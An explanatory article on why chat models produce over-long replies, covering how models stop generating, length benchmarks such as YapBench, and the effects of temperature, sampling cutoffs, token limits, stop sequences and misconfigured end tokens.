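# Why deployed language models give over-long responses

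## When is a response too long, and how common is it?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. Users often find the assistants' replies too long. For example, a question with a one-word answer can get two paragraphs, a bulleted list and an offer of further help. The extra text takes time to read. It also costs the deployer, meaning whoever builds a product on the model, more money, since most providers charge by the amount of text the model produces. IT Brew's *How keeping LLM responses short can boost your AI plans* describes a plugin named Caveman that developers use to cut replies to the essentials. Its creator, Julius Brussee, had noticed how much of his spending went on "pleasantries, hedging, transitions, and chatty language".

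### How a model writes, and how it stops

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 100 tokens make about 75 English words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. To write a response, the model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

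A response ends when the model produces a special end token, one of the entries in its vocabulary, so the length is not fixed in advance. If the end token had a one-in-two chance of appearing after each sentence, responses would average two sentences; at one in ten, they would average ten. If the model never produces the end token, the software has to stop it, either at a token limit (a maximum number of tokens) or at a stop sequence (a string the deployer has told the software to watch for).

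Training sets the probabilities, usually in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. A model at this stage continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate example responses, including where a response normally ends. In the last stage, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more probable. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. If the scores favour longer text, the model's responses grow longer.

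### What counts as too long

A response is too long when a shorter one would serve the request as well. The length needed depends on the task. Brady Lewis, who runs AI projects at a marketing consultancy, told IT Brew that he restricts the output for routine reports but wants the extra information and suggestions when the task is to build a website.

Researchers have defined over-long responses in two ways. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, count a response as verbose if it could be compressed into fewer tokens without changing its meaning. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, compare a response with the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient. These definitions can give different results. For example, a model asked for the largest planet might reply "Jupiter" and add the planet's diameter. Under the first definition,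 the reply could escape being counted as verbose, because cutting the diameter would change its meaning. It is still too long under the second, since the user only asked for the planet's name. The second definition is the one that matters for most complaints about length.

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) had two researchers label the parts of 500 responses by ten models to mostly factual questions. The core answer made up about 42% of the text. Additional information, such as a remark on art and culture in an answer about the capital of France, took up about 21%, and explanations of how the model reached the answer another 11.5%. About 18% was irrelevant to the question, and only 5.2% was conversational extras such as "I hope that helps!" Most of the rest repeated earlier content. The annotators agreed fairly well on a shared sample but often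 differed over what was redundant, so the smaller shares are rough. In about 19% of the responses the core answer did not come first, usually because the model opened with conversational preamble. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of writing habits across eight developers' models, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) also identify headings, caveats and stock invitations to continue as surplus.

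The irrelevant 18% should be considered separately from the rest, because much of it comes from a few models that seem not to stop. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 1,672 tokens on questions about tweets, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 23 and the reference answers averaged four. The software cut responses off at about 2,000 tokens, so Phi-3-mini's average suggests that many of its responses never reached an end token. Such responses are unlikely to have the same cause as an unnecessary polite closing line.

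Token counts can also overstate the length of the response that the user reads. Many recent models produce reasoning before the visible response, and Wu and colleagues warn that reported token totals can merge the two. On one dataset of general instructions, Poddar and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 669 tokens, more than four times the 152 of Gemma-2-9B, which has no separate reasoning stage. But reasoning made up 73.8% of the 669, leaving roughly 175 tokens of visible response, not much more than Gemma's.

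### YapBench

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues released in January 2026, is the broadest measurement of visible over-length. Its 304 English prompts clearly need only short answers. Sixty are empty or unclear inputs, such as "help", a row of emoji or the number 42, for which the best reply is a brief request for clarification. Another 126 are factual questions with one stable answer, and 118 are requests for a single line of code or command.

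Each prompt has a baseline, the minimal sufficient answer. Borisov and colleagues wrote the baselines themselves and cut each one until removing anything more would have made it wrong or unclear. They rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. The baseline for "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell". For a prompt consisting of a row of dots, it is "Could you clarify your question?"

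The score for one prompt is the number of characters beyond the baseline. If $L_i(M)$ is the length of model $M$'s response to prompt $i$, and $B_i$ the length of the baseline, then

$$\text{YapScore}_i(M) = \max\{0,\ L_i(M) - B_i\}.$$

Characters are a better unit than tokens because different models split the same text into different tokens. The count leaves out Markdown formatting symbols. A 147-character reply about the freezing point of water scores 146 against the one-character baseline "0". The YapIndex is the average of the median scores in the three categories, weighted equally. Using medians keeps a few very long responses from dominating the result, but it also hides how often such responses occur.

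Borisov and colleagues sent every prompt on its own, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer places before the user's messages). They set temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and excluded separately reported reasoning from the count. The leaderboard has 76 entries from 62 models, since some models ran both with and without a reasoning mode. A selection, in characters beyond the baseline:

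| Model | YapIndex | Unclear inputs | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| gpt-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| gpt-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| claude-opus-4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| gpt-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| gpt-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
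| glm-4.5 | 1427 | 1199.5 | 985.5 | 2096 |

The best score, about 23 characters, is from gpt-3.5-turbo, the oldest kind of model on the list. Scores in the middle of the leaderboard are near 274 characters, or about 45 extra words on an answer that needed only a few. Over-length is therefore common on these prompts, but it varies widely by model and type of prompt. GPT-5 was the tersest model on factual questions but wrote at length when the input was unclear, while GPT-4o was brief on unclear input and added its excess text mainly to code answers. Turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect on the length of the visible text. It barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's score (97 to 99.2), halved DeepSeek-V3.2's and tripled Qwen-plus's.

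Newer models do not seem to have become reliably briefer, but the evidence that they have become wordier is weak. Across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21. Borisov and colleagues take this to suggest that over-length tends to increase over time, but release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and the correlation falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 57 models (about 0.26). *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate from Epoch AI that shows a much steeper trend, with mean output on benchmark questions growing about 2.2-fold a year for non-reasoning models and fivefold for reasoning models. The two results are compatible, because many benchmark questions need worked solutions and total output includes useful text.

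Even refined baselines could not show that users prefer the minimal answer, and they would not work for requests for advice or an essay, where people would not agree on a minimum. YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that almost any assistant model can answer the factual and coding prompts. Borisov and colleagues concede some subjectivity in the baselines, and their examples give the freezing point of water as both "0°C" and "0". That two-character difference is small compared with a typical excess of hundreds of characters, but it could affect the order of adjacent models at the top of the table.

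Poddar and colleagues had already found a similar pattern using reference answers that came mostly from people and were not written to be minimal. Nearly all of their 12 models wrote longer answers than the references on all five datasets, and GPT-3.5-turbo was again the briefest. Because both sets of references led to similar results, YapBench's result is unlikely to come from unusually short baselines.

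Few results are available for later models. YapBench has a live leaderboard intended to include new releases, but no scores for the flagship models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, appear to be public. Wu and colleagues, whose review runs to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of the newest releases and mixed user reports, with some users still complaining and others praising clearer prose. They also note that on 25 September Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version under the same name. An undated length measurement may therefore come from an earlier version of a model than the one now in use.

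### Wordiness and uncertainty

Earlier work linked wordiness to uncertainty. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models questions with reference answers of at most three words, told them to answer as concisely as possible, and counted any response over three tokens as verbose. They called this behaviour "verbosity compensation", after the way people hesitate and talk around a question when unsure. Four of the five datasets required the model to find an answer in long documents, and the fifth was adapted from a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

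Every model gave verbose responses on every dataset. Llama-3-70B had the lowest rate, with 13.6% of its responses verbose, and GPT-4o averaged 29.4%. The 50.4% in the paper's abstract is GPT-4o's rate on one dataset, which has questions about books and film scripts. Some of the verbose answers were vague, such as "It is very large" for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items. Others repeated the question or listed several candidate answers, apparently to include the right one.

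Verbose responses were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. Verbose responses scored about 12 points lower on average, even though recall should favour longer responses, which have more chances to include the right words. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 9 points higher when it was verbose on the questions about books and film scripts.

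They measured uncertainty by perplexity (how improbable a text is to the model) for open models and by disagreement among repeated answers for a closed one. Both rose with response length. They propose that this happens because models generate text one token at a time. When no informative first token stands out, the model may choose a safe, uninformative one, such as the opening of a restated question. The sentence cannot end there, so the model has to continue.

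The result is suggestive, but hard questions could cause both the errors and the extra words. The three-token threshold is also strict. "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" counts as verbose because it includes the runner's time as well as his name.

Newer work supports this only in part. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong responses were longer than correct ones in all four pairings of model and dataset. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern for nearly all the models it covers, even for responses well below the length limit. These results concern reasoning chains more than the text a user reads. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found the pattern in reasoning models but no stable link between length and correctness in general-purpose ones.

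For ordinary answers, the link between length and error looks weak or absent. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, put 169 radiology questions to 34 models. Correct responses had a median of 280 tokens and incorrect ones 256, a negligible difference, with the correct responses slightly longer. When the models also received a report of retrieved evidence, the medians were 660 and 668. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which covers questions from citizens, the most accurate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also the most verbose. Hedging is a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and only 24.7% of their wrong ones.

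These findings may differ because Zhang and colleagues had told the models to be brief. Under that instruction, extra words may well be a sign that a model is having trouble with the question. Without it, a model's default length (how much it writes when the prompt does not mention length) probably obscures that sign. Uncertainty is also a poor explanation for long answers to YapBench's factual questions, since nearly every assistant model can answer them and many still do so at length.

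### Possible causes

It makes sense to check the possible causes in order of how easily a deployer can change them. Settings come first: temperature, token limits, stop sequences, and the formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. The prompt comes next, including any examples in it. Correcting the prompt fixes over-length that the prompt caused, but not over-length that comes from training. In training, the example responses may have taught the model to write long responses by default, or the rewards may have favoured longer responses even when their content was no better.

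YapBench gives some reason to suspect training as a cause of over-long responses, since its testers supplied no system prompt and set temperature to zero where they could. However, the logged reasoning of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, mentions a system prompt telling it to be helpful and engaging. Either the software inserted a default prompt or the model hallucinated one.

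## Does temperature make responses longer?

Raising the temperature can make a response shorter or longer, depending on how the end token's probability compares with those of other tokens at the points where the response could stop. Direct measurements are scarce, but in one from 2026, length barely changed across ordinary temperatures. But at a temperature of zero, a model can repeat itself until something cuts it off, and at very high temperatures its text stops making sense.

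### How temperature changes the chance of stopping

The probabilities of the next token start out as scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between token scores, which favours the most likely tokens, while higher temperatures narrow the gaps and make unlikely tokens more probable. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1, so software treats a temperature of zero as always picking that token, which is called greedy decoding.

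The end token is part of the same calculation. Its probability matters most at the few points where a response could reasonably stop, such as the end of a complete sentence. Suppose it has the same probability $p$ at each of these points, as in the earlier example of a one-in-ten chance after each sentence. The response reaches the second point with probability $1-p$, the third with probability $(1-p)^2$, and so on, so the expected number of stopping points it reaches is

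$$1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{p}.$$

Two invented cases show how temperature $T$ affects $p$, the probability of the end token. In the first, the model leans towards continuing. The end token scores 2 below its only rival, perhaps the first word of another sentence, so $p = 1/(1+e^{2/T})$. In the second, the model leans towards stopping. The end token scores 2 above one rival and 8 above each of 1,000 unlikely tokens, so $p = 1/(1+e^{-2/T}+1000\,e^{-8/T})$.

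| Temperature | Leaning towards continuing: $p$ | Expected stopping points | Leaning towards stopping: $p$ | Expected stopping points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 56 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.05 | 20 |

So the same change in temperature shortens the response in the first case and lengthens it in the second. The reversal comes from the 1,000 unlikely tokens, which together hold 23% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and 93% at a temperature of 2. When a response continues because the software drew one of these tokens, the next word does not fit, so the extra length looks like noise rather than ordinary wordiness.

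Real responses mix the two cases because the end token's probability changes from one possible stopping point to the next. Temperature also changes the words that come before each of those points. The formula shows that both effects are possible, but not which will be larger for a given model and prompt.

Changing the end token's score alone has a more predictable effect. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) proposes this for small reasoning models that write too much. The method divides only that score by a number below 1. If the score is positive, this raises it, making the model more likely to stop at every point. A deployer needs access to the scores to do this, which an ordinary temperature setting does not provide.

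### Measured lengths

Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) measured response length as a side question in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* They asked chat models about COVID-19 research and treatments at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. When the models answered from their own knowledge, the mean length stayed between 150.9 and 152.1 tokens. When the prompt also contained passages from scientific articles, the mean rose from 259.5 tokens at the lowest temperature to 268.9 at the highest, an increase of under 4%.

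The prompt affected response length much more than temperature did. Responses were over 70% longer when the prompt included the articles, but that prompt also asked for a detailed answer, so the articles may not account for the whole increase.

This evidence is limited because the study used only 12 questions and older models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5), and Salari and colleagues do not say which of them produced the length figures. The average could also have stayed stable while some answers grew and others shrank. The highest temperature tested was 0.9, which is too low for unlikely tokens to often replace the end token. Still, the study covers the settings that most deployers would use, and it gives no sign that moving between them turns a short answer into a long one. No similar measurement appears to be public for the flagship chat models of 2026.

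### How top-k and top-p can exclude the end token

Deployers often combine temperature with a rule that discards unlikely tokens before the software draws one. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%. The software then draws from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

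These rules can make stopping more likely. In the second case above, the end token's probability was 0.05 at a temperature of 2. Top-k sampling with $k=50$ discards all but 48 of the 1,000 unlikely tokens, which raises the end token's probability to about 0.45.

Sampling cutoffs such as top-p can also make stopping impossible. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the end token has a 12% probability and a rival token has 88%. Top-p sampling at 90% keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90%, so it keeps both. At a temperature of 0.5, the rival's probability rises to 98%, so top-p keeps only the rival, and the end token's probability falls from about one in 56 to zero. If a cutoff excludes the end token at every stopping point, the response cannot end by itself, however small the excluded probability was each time.

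This example assumes that the software applies temperature before discarding tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three common programs for running open models (HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang) use this order by default, while llama.cpp uses the reverse. With the reverse order, top-p would keep the end token in the example even at 0.5. The same model with the same settings can therefore have a different chance of stopping in different software.

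### Repetition loops

Greedy decoding is the most extreme version of such a rule, since it keeps only one token at each step. If the end token had a probability of 0.4 at every stopping point and a token that continues the response had the other 0.6, greedy decoding would never end the response. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would end it after two or three stopping points on average.

In the meantime, the model often repeats itself in a loop. Text that has already repeated a phrase tends to repeat it again, and models learn this from their training data. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, its first word may become the most likely token to follow its last word. Greedy decoding then picks that word, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. Sampling can break the loop because the software sometimes draws a different word or the end token. With greedy decoding, the loop continues until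 the growing text changes which token ranks first or the software reaches its token limit.

### Early work on responses that never end

*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) shows that sampling from the full vocabulary always ends eventually if the model's internal values stay within bounds. The formula for turning scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, and in these models the end token's probability stays above some fixed minimum $\xi$. The chance that a response is still running after $t$ tokens is therefore at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

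A response is no longer guaranteed to end when the decoding rule discards tokens. Welleck and colleagues proved this by constructing a model in which the end token always has some probability but ranks last. Any rule that discards even the lowest-ranked token therefore removes the end token at every step, and the response never ends. The proof covers greedy decoding, top-k and top-p. It shows that endless responses are possible, but not how often they occur in models that people use.

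To find out how often continuations never end, the researchers trained small networks on Wikipedia paragraphs and counted continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. With full sampling, none did. With greedy decoding, 12.35% did for the simpler kind of network and 1.53% for the other. With top-k and top-p, at most 0.13% did, even at very restrictive settings. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the researchers lowered the limit to 500 tokens. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of continuations reached it, though some might have ended later.

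One remedy was to keep the end token in the candidate group at every step. The other was to redesign the model so that the end token's probability could only rise as the text grew longer. The redesign cut GPT-2's rate to zero but made the model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25.

A probability that only rises is a poor match for language. As Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, point out, a text might end after "I am a boy" or go on with "and you are a girl". Once it has gone on, the chance of stopping should drop sharply until the next clause is complete. Their design lets the probability rise and fall but puts a rising minimum under it. At token $t$ the minimum is

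$$1-(1-\epsilon)^t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that the designer chooses. Because the minimum approaches 1, every response must end eventually.

In practice, the improvement depended on $\epsilon$. With greedy decoding, ordinary GPT-2 failed to end within 1,000 tokens in 27% of cases, averaged over ten training runs. The new design reduced this to 23% at $\epsilon=0.00001$, the value that gave the best text prediction, and to 7% at $\epsilon=0.0005$, with slightly worse prediction. The gain at the lower value was small because, under the formula, the minimum probability of the end token does not reach one half, the level at which greedy decoding is certain to choose it, until about 69,000 tokens. Changing the sampling rule worked better. Choi and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-2 always ended within 1,000 tokens when they used top-k sampling with $k$ as low as 2.

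These rates do not carry over to current assistants, because GPT-2 was not trained as a chat assistant. The mechanism still applies to any model whose software discards tokens.

### Long generation in recent open models

Newer evidence on loops comes from Roush and colleagues, who tested 29 openly available models, with between 1 billion and 122 billion parameters, at several temperatures and under several rules for discarding tokens. They could not include closed models because providers do not let users control the sampling rule.

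In one stress test, the researchers had ten of the models write novels from eight premises. They blocked the end token so that every response ran to 16,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if, from some point onwards, at least 80% of its remaining 1,000-token sections consisted largely of repeated 32-token sequences. In a second version, the model could end its response, but each time it did, the software sent "Continue." until the total reached 16,000 tokens. The paper lists nine models for this version in one place and seven in another.

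The table gives the share of responses that ended in a loop. Top-nσ is a newer rule that keeps only tokens whose scores lie close to the highest score. It keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

| Sampling rule | End token blocked, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Free to stop, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 41% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Top-k (50) | 56% | 0% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
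| Top-p (90%) | 95% | 5% | 0% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Top-nσ | 100% | 90% | 71% | 39% | 32% | 26% |

With greedy decoding, every response looped when the software blocked the end token, and 88% looped when the model could stop. Six newer models looped less with the end token blocked, but 81% of their greedy responses still looped.

Under most sampling rules, higher temperatures seem to stop the loops by ruining the text. A second language model graded the writing from 1 to 10. Under top-p, it gave the opening section 5.2 at a temperature of 1 and 1.0 at a temperature of 2, where Roush and colleagues describe the text as "word salad". The quality fell because top-p kept far more candidate tokens at each step, typically two at a temperature of 1 and about 90,000 at a temperature of 2, most of them unsuitable. Top-nσ kept the writing near its original quality at both temperatures, and most of its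 loops remained.

A repetition penalty reduces looping more directly, by lowering the probability of tokens that would extend a repeated sequence. In tests on eight of the models at a temperature of 1, one such penalty cut the loop rate from 95–100% to 27–38%, but quality scores barely changed.

These loop rates don't apply to ordinary chat, because the prompts asked for at least 30,000 words and told the model not to stop early. Even the models that could stop were repeatedly told to continue. A more realistic test asked for at least 2,000 words and let each response end naturally. At a temperature of 1, at least 90% of responses under every rule that discards tokens were coherent throughout and free of loops. Roush and colleagues report loops and quality but not response length, so their study doesn't show whether temperature lengthens responses that end normally.

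Greedy decoding can also cause loops on ordinary tasks. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, 50% to 61% of the reasoning that small and mid-sized models produced this way ended in a loop. A user might then wait a long time for a visible response or never get one. If an open model running at a temperature of zero keeps repeating a phrase, it makes sense to try a moderate temperature before looking for a deeper cause.

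### Which current models accept these settings

Many deployers of the newest closed models cannot adjust temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot use either setting with them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but Terra defaults to "medium", so a developer has to turn its reasoning off before setting a temperature.

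Anthropic has also restricted these settings. It told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p but not both. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), a study of long prompts, tried to set temperature to zero on every call to four other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always accepted the setting, but Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always returned an error, so the researchers had to use the providers' defaults.

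The restriction is not always visible. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A developer using OpenRouter could compare two temperatures, find no difference in length, and wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect, when both requests had run at the same setting.

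Developers who use Claude Opus 5.5 or one of Google's Gemini models should check the current documentation and test whether the temperature setting works. Sending the same open-ended prompt several times at temperature 0 and several times at 1 is usually enough. If the setting works, the responses at 0 should be nearly identical and those at 1 should vary. If both groups vary equally, the provider is probably ignoring the setting, and changing it will not shorten responses.

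## What do token limits, stop sequences and verbosity settings control?

Token limits and stop sequences control where the software cuts a response off, but they do not make the model write more concisely. A verbosity setting influences the writing itself but does not enforce a length. Reasoning effort mainly changes how much the model reasons before it answers, so lowering it may not shorten the visible response. People who run open models also have to rule out a wrong end token or message format, which can make a model go on writing after its answer is complete.

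### Token limits

The software enforces a token limit by counting tokens as the model produces them. The limit is not normally part of the model's input, so the model assigns the same probabilities whether the limit is 100 tokens or 10,000. If the full response would have been 400 tokens, a limit of 150 cuts it off after the first 150. A tight limit could therefore keep the preamble and other padding but remove an answer that comes late in the response.

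Average lengths can hide this damage. Suppose a response has a chance $p$ of ending after each sentence, and the limit leaves room for $n$ sentences. The share of responses that the software cuts off is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

and the average length of the text that remains is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

sentences. With a one-in-ten chance of ending and room for five sentences, the average falls from 10 sentences to 4.1, but 59% of the responses are unfinished. A deployer who looked only at the average would think the limit had worked.

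Anthropic's *Reducing latency* treats asking for shorter responses and setting a token limit as separate steps. In a 2024 edition, Anthropic warned that the limit may cut a response off mid-sentence or mid-word, and called it "a blunt technique" best suited to multiple-choice or short-answer responses where the answer comes right at the beginning.

In an example from OpenAI, the prompt asks for a summary of about 80 words and the token limit is 120. Eighty words come to roughly 107 tokens, so the request keeps the summary short and the limit only matters if the model overshoots. OpenAI also points out that it offers no setting for a minimum length. The limit is only a maximum, so raising it does not encourage the model to write more.

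With reasoning models, the token limit usually covers both the reasoning and the visible response, so a model with a low limit can run out of tokens before it writes anything for the user. Anthropic's example for Claude Haiku 5.5 sets a limit of 1,024 tokens at the lowest effort level and leaves part of that for reasoning. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends a limit of at least 64,000 tokens at the two highest effort levels.

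A model can take a token limit into account if it has information about the limit. Anthropic offers a "task budget" for long jobs in which Claude uses tools over many steps. The software inserts a running countdown of the remaining tokens into the conversation, and Claude uses it to pace the work and finish in an orderly way. The technology site AllThings.How calls the ordinary limit, by contrast, "invisible to the model". Claude can exceed a task budget, so Anthropic advises setting an ordinary limit too. The smallest task budget it accepts is 20,000 tokens, which is far too large to shorten a chat reply.

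### Telling a finished response from a cut one

Providers report why each response ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the possible values for Claude, of which four bear on length:

| Reported value | What happened | What it means for a response that seems too long |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model ended the response itself | The limit played no part, so the prompt or the training is the likelier cause |
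| `max_tokens` | The response reached the token limit | The model had more to write, or would not have stopped |
| `stop_sequence` | The text matched one of the deployer's stop sequences | The deployer's own setting chose the end point |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The response filled the context window, the most text the model can handle at once | The software cut the response, even if the deployer's limit was higher |

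An ordinary over-long response ends with `end_turn`. The model wrote everything it was going to write, and there was too much of it.

When `max_tokens` cuts a response off at 300 tokens, it can be hard to tell whether the response was usefully long or would never have ended. Raising the limit helps distinguish the two. If the response then ends by itself at 450 tokens, the old limit was too low. If it reaches the limit at both 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, the model is failing to stop. It may be stuck in a repetition loop, or the software may be failing to detect the model's end token.

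A higher token limit exposes a model's failure to stop but does not cause it. In *Model doesn't stop generating*, a user of a converted copy of Meta's Llama 3 reported that the model did not stop with the limit set to 1,024 tokens. Meta's sample code for Llama 3 used a limit of 256, at which the same fault would have looked like a slightly rambling answer that broke off.

Older records may not allow this check. According to the documentation for clust, an unofficial programming library for Claude, an earlier Anthropic interface did not distinguish a natural ending from a stop sequence, so a response cut short by a stop sequence could look finished. When text is streamed to the user as the model writes it, Anthropic sends the stop reason only in an update near the end, so a program has to record it separately.

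Some programs also continue cut-off responses automatically, so users can receive more text than the limit allows. Anthropic publishes sample code that checks whether a response stopped because it reached `max_tokens`, asks Claude to continue from where it left off, and joins the pieces. The code makes up to three requests of 4,096 tokens each, so a user could receive about 12,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Sampling responses from Claude beyond the max tokens limit* (2024) describes a similar method, which gives Claude its own unfinished text to extend. If lowering the limit doesn't change what users receive, it makes sense to look for code like this.

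### Stop sequences

A stop sequence ends a response when the generated text matches it, regardless of what the text means. Modular, which makes software for running models, documents three checks for the end of a response. The software first checks whether the newest token is on its list of end tokens, then whether the latest tokens match a listed sequence. Finally, it converts the tokens into text and ends the response if it finds any of the deployer's stop strings.

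OpenAI's help page gives "6." as an example of a stop sequence. In a numbered list, the software stops the model when it starts the sixth item, so the user gets five. This is useful when a model tends to add items nobody asked for. It doesn't shorten the first five items, though, and if the model would have put its best suggestion seventh, the user never sees it.

The same stop sequence can also fail to match. If the model writes "6)" or uses bullets, "6." never appears and the list continues. Matching is exact, so a stop sequence of "END" does nothing if the model writes "End".

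A stop sequence can also match in the wrong place. If the stop sequence is "6." and the first item in the list ends with "in 2016.", the software cuts the list after one item. A price of $6.50 would have the same effect. "END", one of the stop sequences in Anthropic's sample code, also occurs in "WEEKEND" and "SEND". Putting a line break before "6." prevents most false matches, because the software then stops only when a new line begins with "6.". Anthropic reports which stop sequence ended the response, so these mistakes are easy to find.

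OpenAI's help page mentions support for stop sequences for its older Chat Completions interface but not for the newer Responses interface. A developer who moves between the two should check that stop sequences still work.

### When an open model runs past its end token

With a hosted model such as Claude or GPT-6, the provider handles the end token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are public, has to configure it correctly themselves.

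Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, with special tokens that mark where each message begins, who wrote it and where it ends. The model receives the whole conversation as one document. The software that runs the model must arrange new messages in the same layout, usually with a template that comes with the model. The software also needs a list of the tokens that end a response. A mistake in the template or the list can make the model keep generating text after the response should have ended.

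Llama 3's list of stop tokens contained a mistake when Meta released the model in 2024. The model has one special token for the end of a text and another for the end of a turn (one message in a conversation). The chat version ended its responses with the end-of-turn token, but its configuration set the software to stop only at the end-of-text token. A user described the mismatch in *Update generation_config.json*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

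The model finished its answer and produced the end-of-turn token, but the software did not recognise the token and continued generating. Because a user message usually follows an assistant message in the conversation layout, the model began to write the user's next message. It could then answer that message, write another, and continue until it reached the token limit. One person in the discussion reported that the model "will generate new text for the user". Another wrote that it "will not shut up", even when told to say only "START".

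The fix was to add the end-of-turn token to the list in the configuration file. Meta's model card already gave the workaround of passing both tokens to the software with every request. A second discussion titled *Update generation_config.json* proposed the same change for the larger 70-billion-parameter model. Meta soon corrected its own files, according to hypocoristique in *Fix eos_token in tokenizer_config.json*, a proposal to make the same correction in a copy of the model.

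The change to the configuration file did not immediately work for everyone. One user found that the model stopped writing the user's messages but produced endless empty assistant messages. A contributor replied with working code that used the corrected file and the model's own template. When asked for a haiku, with a limit of 128 tokens, the model wrote three lines and stopped.

In a popular program for running models at home, another user had to both add the end-of-turn token as a stop sequence and turn off an option that removes special tokens from the text. With that option on, the program had probably deleted the token before looking for it, so the stop sequence could never match.

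Applying the Llama 3 fix to a base model can keep it from stopping, because base models have had only pretraining and do not normally use the end-of-turn token. In another discussion, titled *Fix eos_token in tokenizer_config.json*, a user reported that generation never ended for base models when the configuration named that token. Base models needed the end-of-text token instead.

Several of the files name an end token, and these entries can also conflict. According to the documentation of Forgather, a machine-learning toolkit, Hugging Face's standard generation function uses the end-token entry in the generation configuration, not the one listed with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Current chat models often list more than one end token. Later versions of Llama 3 list three, and Qwen 3 lists two. Other programs may read other files, which is one reason a model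 can stop properly in one program and run on in another.

An error in the message layout can have the same result even when the list is right. If a developer types "User:" and "Assistant:" before each message, but the model learned from conversations marked with special tokens, the model may treat the conversation as an ordinary script. Scripts don't usually end after one reply, so the model may write "User:" itself and continue writing both parts. A stop sequence of a line break followed by "User:" would hide the problem, but the proper fix is to use the model's own template.

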